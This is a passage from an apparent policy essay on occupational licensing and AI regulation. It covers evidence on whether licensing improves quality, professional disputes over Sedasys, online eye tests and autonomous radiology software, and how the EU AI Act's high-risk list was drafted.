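Kleiner and Soltas say that we cannot draw conclusions about doctors and lawyers from these results, because every state licenses them. But they found that clients valued licences more in occupations that more states license. Extending that trend to occupations licensed everywhere, they estimated that a licence raises what clients will pay by 50%, enough to make licensing beneficial overall. Nobody can check this extrapolation without a state that leaves those occupations unlicensed. The method also assumes that clients value training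 correctly. If patients underestimate how much a doctor's training protects them, the true benefit is larger, and people usually defend licensing in such cases.

### Whether quality improves

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied over a million requests for home improvements on an American website. Professionals could upload a licence, and the site displayed a badge after checking it, usually a few days later. The badge made no detectable difference to whether a customer hired them, but a first customer review did. In a separate survey, fewer than 1% of people who had recently bought home improvement services named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

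The researchers also found that states and occupations with stricter licensing rules had fewer bids and higher prices, but not better ratings or more customers returning to the site. The published version by Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) reached the same result. This evidence is stronger on everyday satisfaction than on safety. A customer can easily judge whether a painter was late but may not notice dangerous wiring inside a wall, and the researchers say their data could miss rare, costly mistakes.

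The result for teachers is more mixed. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) points out that a stricter licence could keep out weak candidates but also discourage strong ones, who have other well-paid options. The study combined 37 kinds of state requirement from 1991 to 2007 with a survey of 26,280 teachers. It measured a teacher's quality by the average entrance-test scores at the college they had attended, which is an imperfect guide to how well someone teaches. When requirements became stricter by one standard deviation, quality at the tenth percentile of secondary teachers rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Quality did not change significantly at the average or near the top, or among elementary teachers. The gain came from requirements to take academic courses, while background checks and teacher tests had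 no reliable effect.

The evidence on medical supervision is less clear than either side of the dispute suggests. Federal rules require a physician to supervise nurse anaesthetists (nurses trained to give anaesthesia), but since 2001 a state's governor has been able to opt out by letter after consulting the state's medical and nursing boards. According to *Assessing the impact of state "opt-out" policy on access to and costs*, most states that opted out said their main reason was to improve access to anaesthesia, and most were sparsely populated. *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, a review about staffing in Britain's National Health Service, reports that 22 states had opted out.

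That review describes the American studies of patient outcomes as contradictory. Some found more deaths when no anaesthesiologist directed the care, while others found no difference. *Integration of advanced practice providers into the Israeli healthcare system* cites a study of 500,000 patient charts that found no more complications or deaths with nurse anaesthetists. Outcomes are hard to compare mainly because patients differ. If hospitals give the sickest patients to physicians, a simple comparison will make nurses look safer than they are, but if nurses work alone mostly in small rural hospitals, it may make them look less safe than they are.

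McMichael (2025), in *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants*, examined the fear that nurse practitioners would take on work beyond their training once states relaxed the rules. He found little evidence that they or physician assistants began to provide specialist services. This weakens one safety argument for supervision, but it does not show how their patients fared. Farronato and colleagues mention two other studies in which more independence for nurses improved "quality", which those studies measured as access to care. Results across this literature are difficult to compare because researchers have classified the same laws in conflicting ways, as McMichael and Markowitz (2023) found in *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws*.

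The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began to license midwives. Most women gave birth at home with either a midwife or a doctor, so the link between the worker and the outcome was unusually direct. After allowing for differences between states and for national trends, they found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or roughly 50 of the about 700 deaths per 100,000 births early in the century. The laws had no similar link with deaths from tetanus or from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, which suggests that better hygiene in general was not the cause.

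Doctors, who competed with midwives for patients, had campaigned for these laws. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, the infection behind about half of maternal deaths, even though studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery, while others thought this impractical and proposed licensing and supervision. The laws saved mothers' lives, even though the profession that supported them was self-interested and had a poor record of its own.

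Midwives were unregulated before these laws, whereas most other studies compare stricter rules with looser ones. The first requirement may remove the most dangerous practitioners, and later additions may achieve much less. More recent evidence from Kiser (2024) is consistent with this, though the licences in that study let practitioners into the market instead of keeping them out. Using birth records from 1989 to 2021, Kiser estimated that home births rose by 20–30% when a state began to license midwives who were not nurses, which gave mothers more choice. There was little sign of any effect on mothers' or babies' health.

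### From licensing people to restricting software

This history is hard to apply to AI because the most dangerous professions are often the best organised. Surgeons and anaesthesiologists can kill a patient with one mistake, and they also have wealthy associations. A risk list with many medical uses of AI would therefore fit both the hazard explanation and the lobbying explanation. Carollo and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same occupation across states and over time. Researchers could do something similar with American state laws on AI therapy, but the EU has a single list for the whole Union, which leaves much less to compare. Complaints about unlicensed practice, which some legal regulators collect, could also measure harm more directly than task descriptions do.

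Nearly all of this evidence is American, and it may be a poor guide to European politics. AI rules may also not last as long as licensing laws, which states almost never repeal. Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one only two years after passing it. Incumbents who hold licences have a strong reason to defend them, while many of the companies affected by a high-risk label would like it removed.

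Professional associations could have a stronger incentive to restrict AI than to restrict people. In Carollo and colleagues' model, rules become too strict when complying is less of a burden for an association's members than for other workers. A law that lets only licensed therapists provide therapy requires no new training from existing therapists, but an AI company could comply only by hiring one. An immigrant accountant in 1913, by contrast, could hope to qualify by becoming a citizen and passing the exam.

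Findings about quality carry over less well to AI. Licensing selects and trains people one at a time, whereas a regulator could test an AI system once and apply the result to every copy, at least until the next update. The weak results for painters and teachers are therefore little guide to whether testing AI would make it safer. The evidence on nurses also does not show that AI is safe without supervision, because nurse practitioners have years of clinical training and licences of their own. They can examine a patient in person and may be better than a chatbot at recognising when a case is beyond them.

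Like midwifery in 1900, AI therapy had few rules of its own until recently, which makes it more plausible that a first standard for competence would prevent serious harm. But the midwifery laws let midwives who met the standard keep working, while the Illinois therapy law gives software no way to qualify. The Illinois law is closer to what doctors who wanted to abolish midwifery sought, and Anderson and colleagues' results come from states that chose licensing instead.

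## Earlier disputes over automated care

Occupational licences restrict people, but machines began taking over licensed tasks well before legislators wrote laws about AI. In three American disputes, over sedation, eye tests and medical scans, the profession that did the work tried to influence how regulators or legislators judged the machine's risk. Software that screens for diabetic eye disease is a contrasting case, because it works without a doctor and Medicare pays for it.

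These cases cannot show how common professional influence is, because the first three are known for the disputes they caused. They are also few compared with the more than 1,000 AI algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

### How the FDA classifies devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Companies can sell most class I devices, such as bandages, without a review. For class II, they usually need a 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III is for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and requires premarket approval based on evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

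A new kind of device with no equivalent automatically goes into class III, the highest class, even if it is not especially dangerous. The company can ask for a lower class through a route called De Novo. The FDA can also restrict who may use a device and where, which may matter more to a profession than the device's class.

### Sedasys and the anaesthesiologists

Propofol is a fast-acting sedative that can stop a patient's breathing, and its FDA label restricts its administration to people trained in general anaesthesia. For a colonoscopy, a nurse could give older sedatives under the gastroenterologist's direction, while an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist could give propofol. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed the Sedasys machine to let the gastroenterologist's own team give propofol. The machine tracked breathing, blood oxygen and other vital signs, and checked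 whether the patient still responded to a vibrating handset. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell too low, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

The FDA put Sedasys in class III. In 2007 the manufacturer ran a randomised trial with 1,000 patients at eight sites, which the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes. Nurses without training in general anaesthesia gave the sedation in both groups, using Sedasys for one and the older sedatives for the other.

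| Outcome | Sedasys | Older sedatives |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| Low blood oxygen, upper endoscopy | 12% | 17% |
| No breathing for over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

Sedasys did significantly better on the trial's main measure in colonoscopy but not in upper endoscopy. The measure combined how often, how far and for how long patients' oxygen levels fell.

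The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) raised concerns about Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted anesthesia device at a meeting of the FDA's advisory panel. In a letter to the FDA, it cited a lack of safety data, limits on how well the device measured oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and the device's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

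The trial gave the last objection some support. Twelve Sedasys patients became too deeply sedated, compared with five in the other group. If the two methods carried equal risk, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. No Sedasys patient died or went to hospital, but a complication that affects one patient in 500 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a group of 496. The machine also let clinicians give an extra dose while a patient was unresponsive or had stopped breathing, provided 90 seconds had passed since the last one.

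Whether Sedasys was safer than existing care depended on which human care it was compared with. The trial suggested that it protected patients' oxygen levels better than the older sedatives did. But no patient in the trial received propofol from an anaesthesiologist, so the trial did not test whether the machine was as safe as the specialists it might replace.

In May 2009 the panel voted 8–2 for approval with conditions, including better training and a staff member whose only duty was to watch the patient. The FDA rejected the machine in 2010 anyway, and the ASA publicly supported the decision. The FDA was concerned that, given the cases of over-sedation, letting more kinds of staff give propofol was not justified, and that the company had not tested how its training programme affected patient outcomes. European and Canadian regulators approved the machine the same year.

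*FDA Reconsiders Approval of Personalized Sedation System*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that Johnson & Johnson appealed and that the FDA agreed to reconsider, which it had done only once before, over 20 years earlier. The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional be on site and available in an emergency. It also required two more studies, with clear criteria for lifting that restriction. One would follow 7,430 patients, and the restriction would stay if anaesthesia professionals had to rescue two of them, or even one because of poor training.

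The restriction addressed a danger seen in the trial but weakened the business case for Sedasys. Clinics without anaesthesia staff could not use the machine, and hospitals with such staff already employed people who could give propofol. HealthLeaders reported that the ASA issued guidance on the machine in 2014 without endorsing it. Not all anaesthesiologists were sceptical. John Pawlowski, who directed thoracic anaesthesia at a Boston hospital, argued that automation was safer because people react more slowly in the third hour of a procedure than in the first.

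Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and Johnson & Johnson dropped it in March 2016. The National Science Foundation's (NSF) *Case study* attributes the failure to weak demand, which it links partly to the ASA's opposition and partly to technical limits, such as needing a clinician to increase the dose. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* also mentions slow sales and a wider restructuring of the company's device business. The machine was never widely used, so it remains largely unknown whether the over-sedation in the trial would have led to serious harm in ordinary practice.

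The ASA had a reasonable safety case in 2009, and the FDA gave its own reasons for agreeing with part of it. The ASA's members also had a financial reason to make that case, because they stood to lose paid work to the machine and gain nothing from it.

### Online eye tests in South Carolina

Opternative, a Chicago company that renamed itself Visibly in 2018, offered an online test for people who needed a new prescription for glasses or contact lenses. Users stood ten feet from a computer screen and answered questions much like those in an ordinary eye-chart test. For $35, an eye doctor licensed in the user's state then reviewed the results and decided whether to write a prescription. The dispute was about whether this review was enough without an in-person examination.

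In May 2016 South Carolina's legislature passed the Eye Care Consumer Protection Law, which bars eye doctors from prescribing lenses based solely on an automated test. The South Carolina Supreme Court's *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners* (2026) records that the state's optometrists' association lobbied for the bill. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it, objecting that it used health rules "to stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry". Legislators overrode the veto within days, by 98 votes to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate. The Institute for Justice's *The Power of Licensing Boards* adds that the American Optometric Association also lobbied for the law, though the Institute is not a neutral source because it represented Opternative in court.

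The main safety objection was that people would skip full eye examinations. An optometry professor and a neuro-ophthalmologist gave written evidence that these examinations can detect glaucoma, diabetes and other diseases before patients notice symptoms. They also warned that badly fitting contact lenses can damage the eye without the wearer noticing. The professor added that users might mistake the online test for a full examination, although Opternative's website told them it was no substitute and advised them to have a full examination every year.

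These risks are plausible, but the evidence was about what an examination can find, not how many users missed one because of the test. The test could delay a diagnosis for someone who would otherwise have visited an optometrist, but not for someone who would have kept wearing their old glasses. Opternative also cited a policy statement from the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the association of medical eye doctors, that an in-person examination is not always necessary before prescribing lenses. The neuro-ophthalmologist replied that eye doctors rarely measure patients for lenses without examining them, unless they have examined them within the past year. A legislature worried only about missed disease could have expressly allowed online renewals for a limited time after a full examination.

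Two weeks after the override, South Carolina enacted a general telemedicine law that let doctors treat patients remotely if they met the same standard of care as in person. Opternative argued that treating lens prescriptions more strictly than other remote prescriptions was unreasonable. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that in most telemedicine the doctor at least sees the patient by photograph or video, while in this case the doctor saw only answers to an automated test.

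In October 2017 the FDA also warned Opternative that it was selling the test without the required clearance. South Carolina's legislators therefore had reason in 2016 to doubt the test, which no federal regulator had cleared. In 2022 the FDA cleared a later version for measuring visual acuity, which is how sharply a person sees. But clearance did not end the state's ban, and it could not resolve the objection about missed disease, since a test can measure acuity accurately without checking for glaucoma.

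Opternative sued in October 2016. The courts spent six years deciding whether it had the right to sue before considering the law itself. In January 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the law under a very lenient standard that required the company to disprove every conceivable justification for it. The justices acknowledged that the experts' statements also gave some support to the opposite conclusion. The ruling therefore shows that legislators could rationally have been thinking of safety, but it does not show that the ban made anyone safer.

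By then the company was offering its technology in 35 states, so researchers could in principle compare late diagnoses of eye disease in those states with late diagnoses elsewhere. The justices cited no such comparison. The court closed by saying it was confident that legislators would keep reviewing the policy as AI and other technology develop. This case has clearer evidence of professional lobbying than the Sedasys case, but weaker evidence of harm.

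### Radiologists and software that reads scans alone

Radiologists have accepted much of the software in their field, so their position depends more on what the software does. In January 2020 the FDA made some programs that mark suspicious areas on scans easier to clear by placing them in class II, as Ridley reported in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. A month later the agency held a workshop where developers proposed ways to authorise software that would read scans without a radiologist.

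The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) responded with a joint letter, described in *Radiologists to FDA* (Oakes, 2020). They saw a role for AI that assists radiologists but wrote that safe autonomous reading was "a long way off". They asked the FDA to wait until supervised AI was in wider use and its performance was better understood. They also wanted companies to test software on images from many sites and the FDA to monitor it after sale. Their objection covered even software that only identifies normal scans, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

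The societies' 2020 argument was reasonable. They cited research in which algorithms often performed poorly on varied patient populations, and they noted that scanners and settings differ between hospitals. A radiologist who reads every scan can catch some of the resulting errors. But the societies' position also fits Fooken and colleagues' model, in which providers support AI until it replaces too much of their paid work. Most screening scans are normal, so software that handles only those could still remove most of the readings.

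In March 2021 the two societies and a third opposed a proposal to exempt several kinds of assistive software from 510(k) review, according to ACR's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021). The RSNA also opposed a narrower exemption that the developer Harrison.ai petitioned for in October 2025. If income were radiologists' only motive, one might expect them to want assistive software to be as cheap and easy to approve as possible.

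In its comments to the FDA, the ACR (2026) asked for tighter conditions if the petition was granted, rather than rejecting it outright. It said its members feared that less FDA review would leave hospitals and practices to check the software themselves, which nobody pays radiologists to do. Concerns about safety and income therefore both gave radiologists reason to want tighter conditions, even for software that helps them.

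One condition was that the main users of exempted software must be able to interpret scans without it. This would help them notice its mistakes, but it would also prevent clinics from using AI to let less specialised staff read scans. The ACR suggested that, if users had this ability, the FDA might assess the software's accuracy alone instead of requiring studies of whether it improves their readings. That might not serve patients well, because without such studies another tool could spread without making radiologists more accurate, as computer-aided detection in mammography did.

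The ACR also wanted companies to connect their products to an independent national registry, and gave its own as an example. In December 2026 it launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). A professional body may well be the best-qualified organisation to run these schemes, but running them gives it an institutional interest in rules that require them.

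The FDA denied the petition in April 2026. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. These reasons overlap with the societies' concerns, but the overlap does not show that the societies persuaded the FDA, which already had long experience with such devices.

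European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced EU certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms in organised screening programmes without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads all remaining scans. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. However, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the company's main study tested a different way of using the software.

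Autonomous reading has now satisfied a European certifier for one narrow use. The radiologists objected six years earlier, when the software was different, so the certification does not show that they were wrong to object. Results from autonomous use in ordinary screening, especially the number of cancers the software passes as normal, would test their objection much better.

### Diabetic eye screening

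Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness without timely treatment. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for this damage in photographs and reports a result without a doctor's review. The agency used the De Novo route and put the system in class II, so autonomy alone does not put a device in the highest-risk class. In a trial of 900 patients at primary-care clinics, the software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. Medicare now pays for this kind of examination.

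The income explanation fits this outcome fairly well. Fooken and colleagues point out that if the software mainly reaches people who would otherwise go unscreened, it takes little income from eye doctors. It may bring them work, because patients who test positive need to see a specialist. Sedasys, by contrast, was a substitute for a service that anaesthesiologists were already selling.

But the hazards also differ. Diabetic eye disease usually develops over years, so a later screening may catch what an earlier one missed, while a sedated patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes. The company that made the screening system had also tested it in the primary-care clinics where it would be used, with no doctor interpreting the images. A regulator who had never heard from either profession could reasonably have treated the two machines differently.

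Online eye tests are a closer comparison, because the main objection to them applies here too. Software that looks only for diabetic damage can miss glaucoma, and a patient with a clear result may skip a full examination. South Carolina's law covers only prescriptions for glasses and contact lenses, so it does not address that risk.

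## How the European Union's high-risk list was drafted

Each of those American disputes concerned one kind of machine and one or two professions. The European Union (EU) had to classify all uses of AI at once in its AI Act, so police forces, banks, lawyers, software companies and rights groups all had a stake in the same text. Much of the drafting record is public. For most entries in Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, the record shows which institution added the entry and the reason given.

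The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, then amend it and negotiate a final text. The Commission set out its ideas in a White Paper in February 2020 and published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and the Act became law in 2024.

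### From risky sectors to risky uses

The White Paper's test for high-risk AI began with the sector. Stolton, a journalist covering the end of the public consultation in June 2020, wrote that the Commission's "critical sectors" included healthcare, transport, police, recruitment and the legal system. The use also had to be risky, so a hospital's appointment calendar would not normally have counted. Still, this approach favoured doctors and lawyers who wanted protection from AI, because their sectors were on the list.

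A year later the Commission stopped classifying risk by sector and listed specific uses instead. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) argues that sectors are a poor guide, because managing documents is low-risk even in a court, while a sector that looks safe can contain a dangerous use. The new list dropped healthcare and the legal system as categories, keeping courts but not private legal practice.

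Having a high-risk list suited businesses better than rights groups, since the main alternative was to regulate every AI system. In the White Paper consultation, which drew over 1,250 comments, 42.5% of respondents supported limiting new requirements to high-risk uses and 30.6% doubted it. Small and medium-sized businesses supported the limit by 51% to 21%, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it.

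### How the Commission screened candidates

The Commission took its first candidates from a draft catalogue of 132 AI applications by two international standards bodies. The published version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2021), includes credit scoring, diagnosis from medical images and a tool to improve clinical decisions in mental healthcare. The Commission added uses from a list that Parliament had drawn up in 2020, from the public consultation and from other sources. The catalogue was an odd starting point for identifying high-risk uses because it recorded what people were building rather than what had gone wrong.

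The Commission then assessed each candidate against ten criteria, including how widely the system was used, whether it could cause more than one kind of harm, whether the people affected were in a weak position, and whether they had a legal remedy. Many of the criteria, such as the severity of the harm and whether people could opt out, are now in Article 7, which governs changes to the list.

None of the ten criteria concerned benefits, so the Commission did not formally compare AI tools with people when it chose the original entries. A hiring tool that discriminated half as often as human recruiters would get no credit for the improvement. Legislators later added benefits to Article 7, but by then the Commission had drafted most of the list. *Recital 52* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) presents the criteria for the first list and for later changes as the same, which isn't quite right for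 benefits.

The European Commission also had little data to apply its criteria to. It acknowledged that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, and said it had relied on the criteria and other sources to compensate. One source was a study it had commissioned, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed harms to safety and basic rights. The study found that bias and discrimination were perhaps the best documented of the risks to rights. This finding fits the list's entries on hiring, credit and public benefits.

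But the review drew partly on cases before courts and data protection agencies, along with work by scientists and civil society groups. A rejected job applicant can sue under discrimination law, which leaves a record, while someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a debt may never find out it was bad. Evidence gathered this way will tend to show more harm where older laws give people a way to complain.

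Existing law had a more direct effect on what the Commission left off the list. Parliament's 2020 list included trading, brokering, taxation, emissions control and election campaigns. The Commission omitted algorithmic trading because a detailed EU regulation already covered it, and election campaigns because it expected two other proposed laws to cover them. It considered brokering, taxation and emissions control sufficiently regulated too, and added that there was not enough evidence of harm from AI in those fields. Brokers usually need some kind of authorisation to work, so the theory that labels protect incumbents would not predict the Commission's rejection of a brokering entry that Parliament had requested.

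Even with good data, the criteria would have left much to judgement, because the Commission gave them no weights and set no score that a use had to reach. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that no specific method for calculating risk has appeared at any stage, from the impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines, even though both the Commission and companies will have to assess risks under the Act. Two conscientious officials could apply all ten criteria to exam-marking software and reach different conclusions, so the criteria leave as much room for honest disagreement as for lobbying.

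### What governments and Parliament changed

Eighteen governments sent written comments on the first part of the proposal in the autumn of 2021. In November the Council's presidency circulated a revised text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021). It added digital infrastructure, insurance, and the control of emissions and pollution to Annex III, and deleted police use of AI for crime analytics. Later drafts dropped the entry on emissions and limited the one on insurance to life and health cover. By December 2022 governments had also removed from the list software that helps police detect deepfakes and software that checks travel documents.

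These deletions benefited the governments' own police and border officers. None of the three explanations for high-risk labels (hazard, professional lobbying and inheritance from older law) accounts for this very well. The officers were users of the software who wanted fewer duties, and nobody was trying to keep a competitor out.

In 2023, Parliament added emotion recognition, the monitoring of students for cheating, and software meant to influence how people vote to the list. It also added most of what Annex III now contains about health: decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare services, the assessment of emergency calls, and the triage of emergency patients. Negotiators rejected another of its additions, the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms.

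The table covers the final list. "Proposal" means the Commission's April 2021 text. The last column names licensed or otherwise regulated workers who might do the same task.

| Listed use | First appeared in | Who wanted it | Main reason given | Licensed competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Proposal | Commission; some rights groups wanted a ban | Biased errors, surveillance | None |
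| Emotion recognition, sorting people by sensitive traits | Parliament, 2023 | Parliament | Discrimination, unreliable results | None |
| Safety of roads, water, gas, heating and electricity | Proposal | Commission; Parliament had listed traffic and energy in 2020 | Danger to many people at once | Some engineers |
| Safety of digital infrastructure | Council, 2021 | Governments | Danger to many people at once | None |
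| Admission to education, marking | Proposal | Commission; Parliament had listed both grading and assessment in 2020 | Effect on a person's career | Teachers |
| Choosing a student's level, detecting cheating | Parliament, 2023 | Parliament | Effect on a person's career | Teachers |
| Hiring and managing workers | Proposal | Commission; Parliament had listed recruitment in 2020 | Livelihoods, discrimination | None |
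| Eligibility for public benefits | Proposal | Commission; Parliament had listed public funds in 2020 | Dependence on the benefits | Social workers, in part |
| Eligibility for healthcare services | Parliament, 2023 | Parliament | Dependence on the services | Doctors, in part |
| Credit scoring | Proposal | Commission; Parliament had listed loans in 2020 | Access to housing and other essentials | None |
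| Life and health insurance | Council, 2021, as all insurance | Governments | Financial exclusion | Actuaries, in some countries |
| Emergency dispatch | Proposal | Commission | Life and health | Few |
| Emergency calls and patient triage | Parliament, 2023 | Parliament | Life and health | Nurses and doctors |
| Police risk assessments, lie detectors, evidence and profiling | Proposal | Commission; rights groups wanted some uses banned | Power of the police over individuals | None |
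| Migration and asylum | Proposal | Commission; rights groups wanted some uses banned | Vulnerability of applicants | None |
| Help for judges with facts and law | Proposal | Commission; bar associations supported it | Fair trial, rule of law | Judges |
| The same in alternative dispute resolution | Parliament, 2023 | Parliament | Fair trial, rule of law | Arbitrators and mediators, in some countries |
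| Influencing votes | Parliament, 2023 | Parliament, which had also listed it in 2020 | Free elections | None |

Several entries in Annex III involve licensed workers, but few of these workers sell the listed task to the public. Teachers who mark exams, nurses who triage patients and judges are nearly all employees or officials making decisions about other people. Annex III consists mostly of such gatekeeping decisions, and it omits services that people buy from professionals, such as a diagnosis, a course of therapy, a will or a tax return.

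This counts against the lobbying explanation, which predicts that labels will cluster where AI competes with licensed work. The idea that the list was inherited from existing discrimination law fits better, but not perfectly. EU discrimination law covers employment, social benefits and education, which all appear in Annex III. But one of its main directives also covers housing, and Annex III, unlike American lists, has no entry for software that screens tenants for private landlords.

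### Why the Commission can't easily add legal or medical advice

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explained that, under the original proposal, the Commission could add uses within the eight existing areas but could not add an area, and Parliament or the Council could veto its additions. The final Act keeps this arrangement.

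A chatbot that tells tenants whether an eviction notice is valid does not fit the area on justice, because it doesn't help a court. Medicine is not one of the eight areas. The Commission might try to fit legal or medical advice into the area on access to essential services, but that area was written for institutions that grant or refuse something. An association of lawyers or doctors that wanted a high-risk label for advice to consumers would probably have to persuade the legislators, not just the Commission.

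### The exemption for preparatory tasks

The drafters also reduced the list's reach without deleting entries. In 2021 the European Commission considered letting each company judge whether its own system was risky, but rejected the idea because companies would face uncertainty and higher costs. The Council, representing national governments, and Parliament later revived part of the idea. In 2022 the Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and in 2023 Parliament wanted the label to apply only where there was a significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) is the compromise between them.

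This is the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk and do only a limited task. The German regulator sets out its four alternative conditions in Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
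- perform a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The provider makes the first judgement about whether its system qualifies, and has to document its reasons.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. Software that converts university application forms into a common format before an admissions officer reads them is plainly doing preparation. If the software also puts the strongest applications at the top, the officer still makes the decision but may never look closely at the bottom half of the pile. Ranking may also involve profiling, which would rule out the exemption anyway.

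### What lawyers asked for

Lawyers are the profession whose part in the drafting is easiest to follow, because their European association commented on it at both ends. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, known as the CCBE, speaks for over a million lawyers. In its October 2021 position, CCBE (2021) welcomed the high-risk label for AI in policing, migration and the courts. But it wanted much more than a label. It asked for:

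- a ban on automated decisions in the justice system, and on tools that would tempt a judge simply to approve a decision the software had prepared;
- a right to a human judge at every stage of a case;
- a ban on predicting crimes or reoffending;
- a definition of "judicial authority";
- the removal of AI that applies the law to "a concrete set of facts" from the tasks that software may help a judge with.

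National bar associations took similar positions. The German Bar Association had argued in 2020 that courts should never fully automate binding decisions (Wahl 2020, *German Bar Association*). The Austrian bar, ÖRAK, welcomed the high-risk label for AI used in courts and wanted the Act to mention the right to a human judge. The German association also complained that the two-way split between high-risk and other systems left little room for risks in between (Pingen 2022, *DAV Position Paper on Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*).

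Lawyers got little of what they asked for. The proposal already labelled AI for courts high risk before they commented on it. The Act does not ban AI that helps judges decide, though according to a recital the final decision must remain a human one. Its ban on predicting that a person will commit a crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act keeps the phrase about a concrete set of facts and does not define "judicial authority". Governments also had doubts about the wording. The Council of the European Union (2021) discussed it in a paper on AI in the justice sector, and the November 2021 draft changed "facts and the law" to "facts or the law", which would have covered more systems. The final text went back to "and".

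In 2025 the Commission consulted again, this time on how to interpret the list. In its response, CCBE (2025) went through 13 examples from the justice system. It considered four of them high-risk:

- a judge who uses AI to find case law;
- a judge who has AI draft a decision and then approves it;
- a prosecutor who uses AI to select and rank evidence for a judge;
- an expert appointed by the court who uses AI to prepare a report.

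It was unsure about AI transcription and translation in an arbitration. It thought the other eight were not high-risk, including every example in which a lawyer uses the system.

In its answers, CCBE gave invented case citations as one reason for treating a judge's legal research as high-risk. It said that a lawyer's research was not high-risk, even when the lawyer unknowingly presents invented sources to a court and argues the case from them. It thought the lawyer's research would qualify for the exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks even if Annex III did cover it. It acknowledged that the same exemptions might apply to the judge's research, but thought the label should apply anyway because of the danger of miscarriages of justice.

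There is a good safety argument for treating lawyers' use of AI differently from judges'. The opponent and the judge can both check a lawyer's sources, while a judge's mistake may go straight into a ruling that nobody can appeal. CCBE made this point about experts hired by one side, whose reports the other side's lawyer will examine. It is also right about the wording, which covers AI used by courts or on their behalf. But opponents don't always have a lawyer, and a judge may not check every citation. The result also suits CCBE's members, who avoid extra duties on the tools they use.

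CCBE did not ask for a label on legal advice to consumers. In the questionnaire's section on whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, it answered only a question about bans, and said that such a basic issue needed a separate, longer consultation. It also said that Annex III does not cover cases where two parties let an AI system decide their dispute and then have an arbitral tribunal turn the result into an enforceable award. An association trying to use the list against competitors could easily have asked for that use to be added.

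Lawyers may not have needed a high-risk label on legal AI. Several member states already reserve legal advice, or parts of it, for licensed lawyers, and if Peltzman is right that groups mainly defend the rules they already have, we would expect lawyers not to seek new ones. A label would also have raised the cost of lawyers' own software. The absence of a request from lawyers is therefore better evidence about Annex III than about whether they try to limit competition elsewhere.

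The lawyers' requests are also evidence about only one profession. They don't show what the European associations of doctors (CPME) and teachers (ETUCE) wanted. Teachers are the more interesting case, because marking is part of their job and is on the list. However, the Commission already had Parliament's 2020 request about grading when it drafted that entry. The label also lets a school use software for marking as long as the provider and the school meet their duties, which would disappoint a union that wanted to reserve marking for teachers.

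### What companies and rights groups asked for

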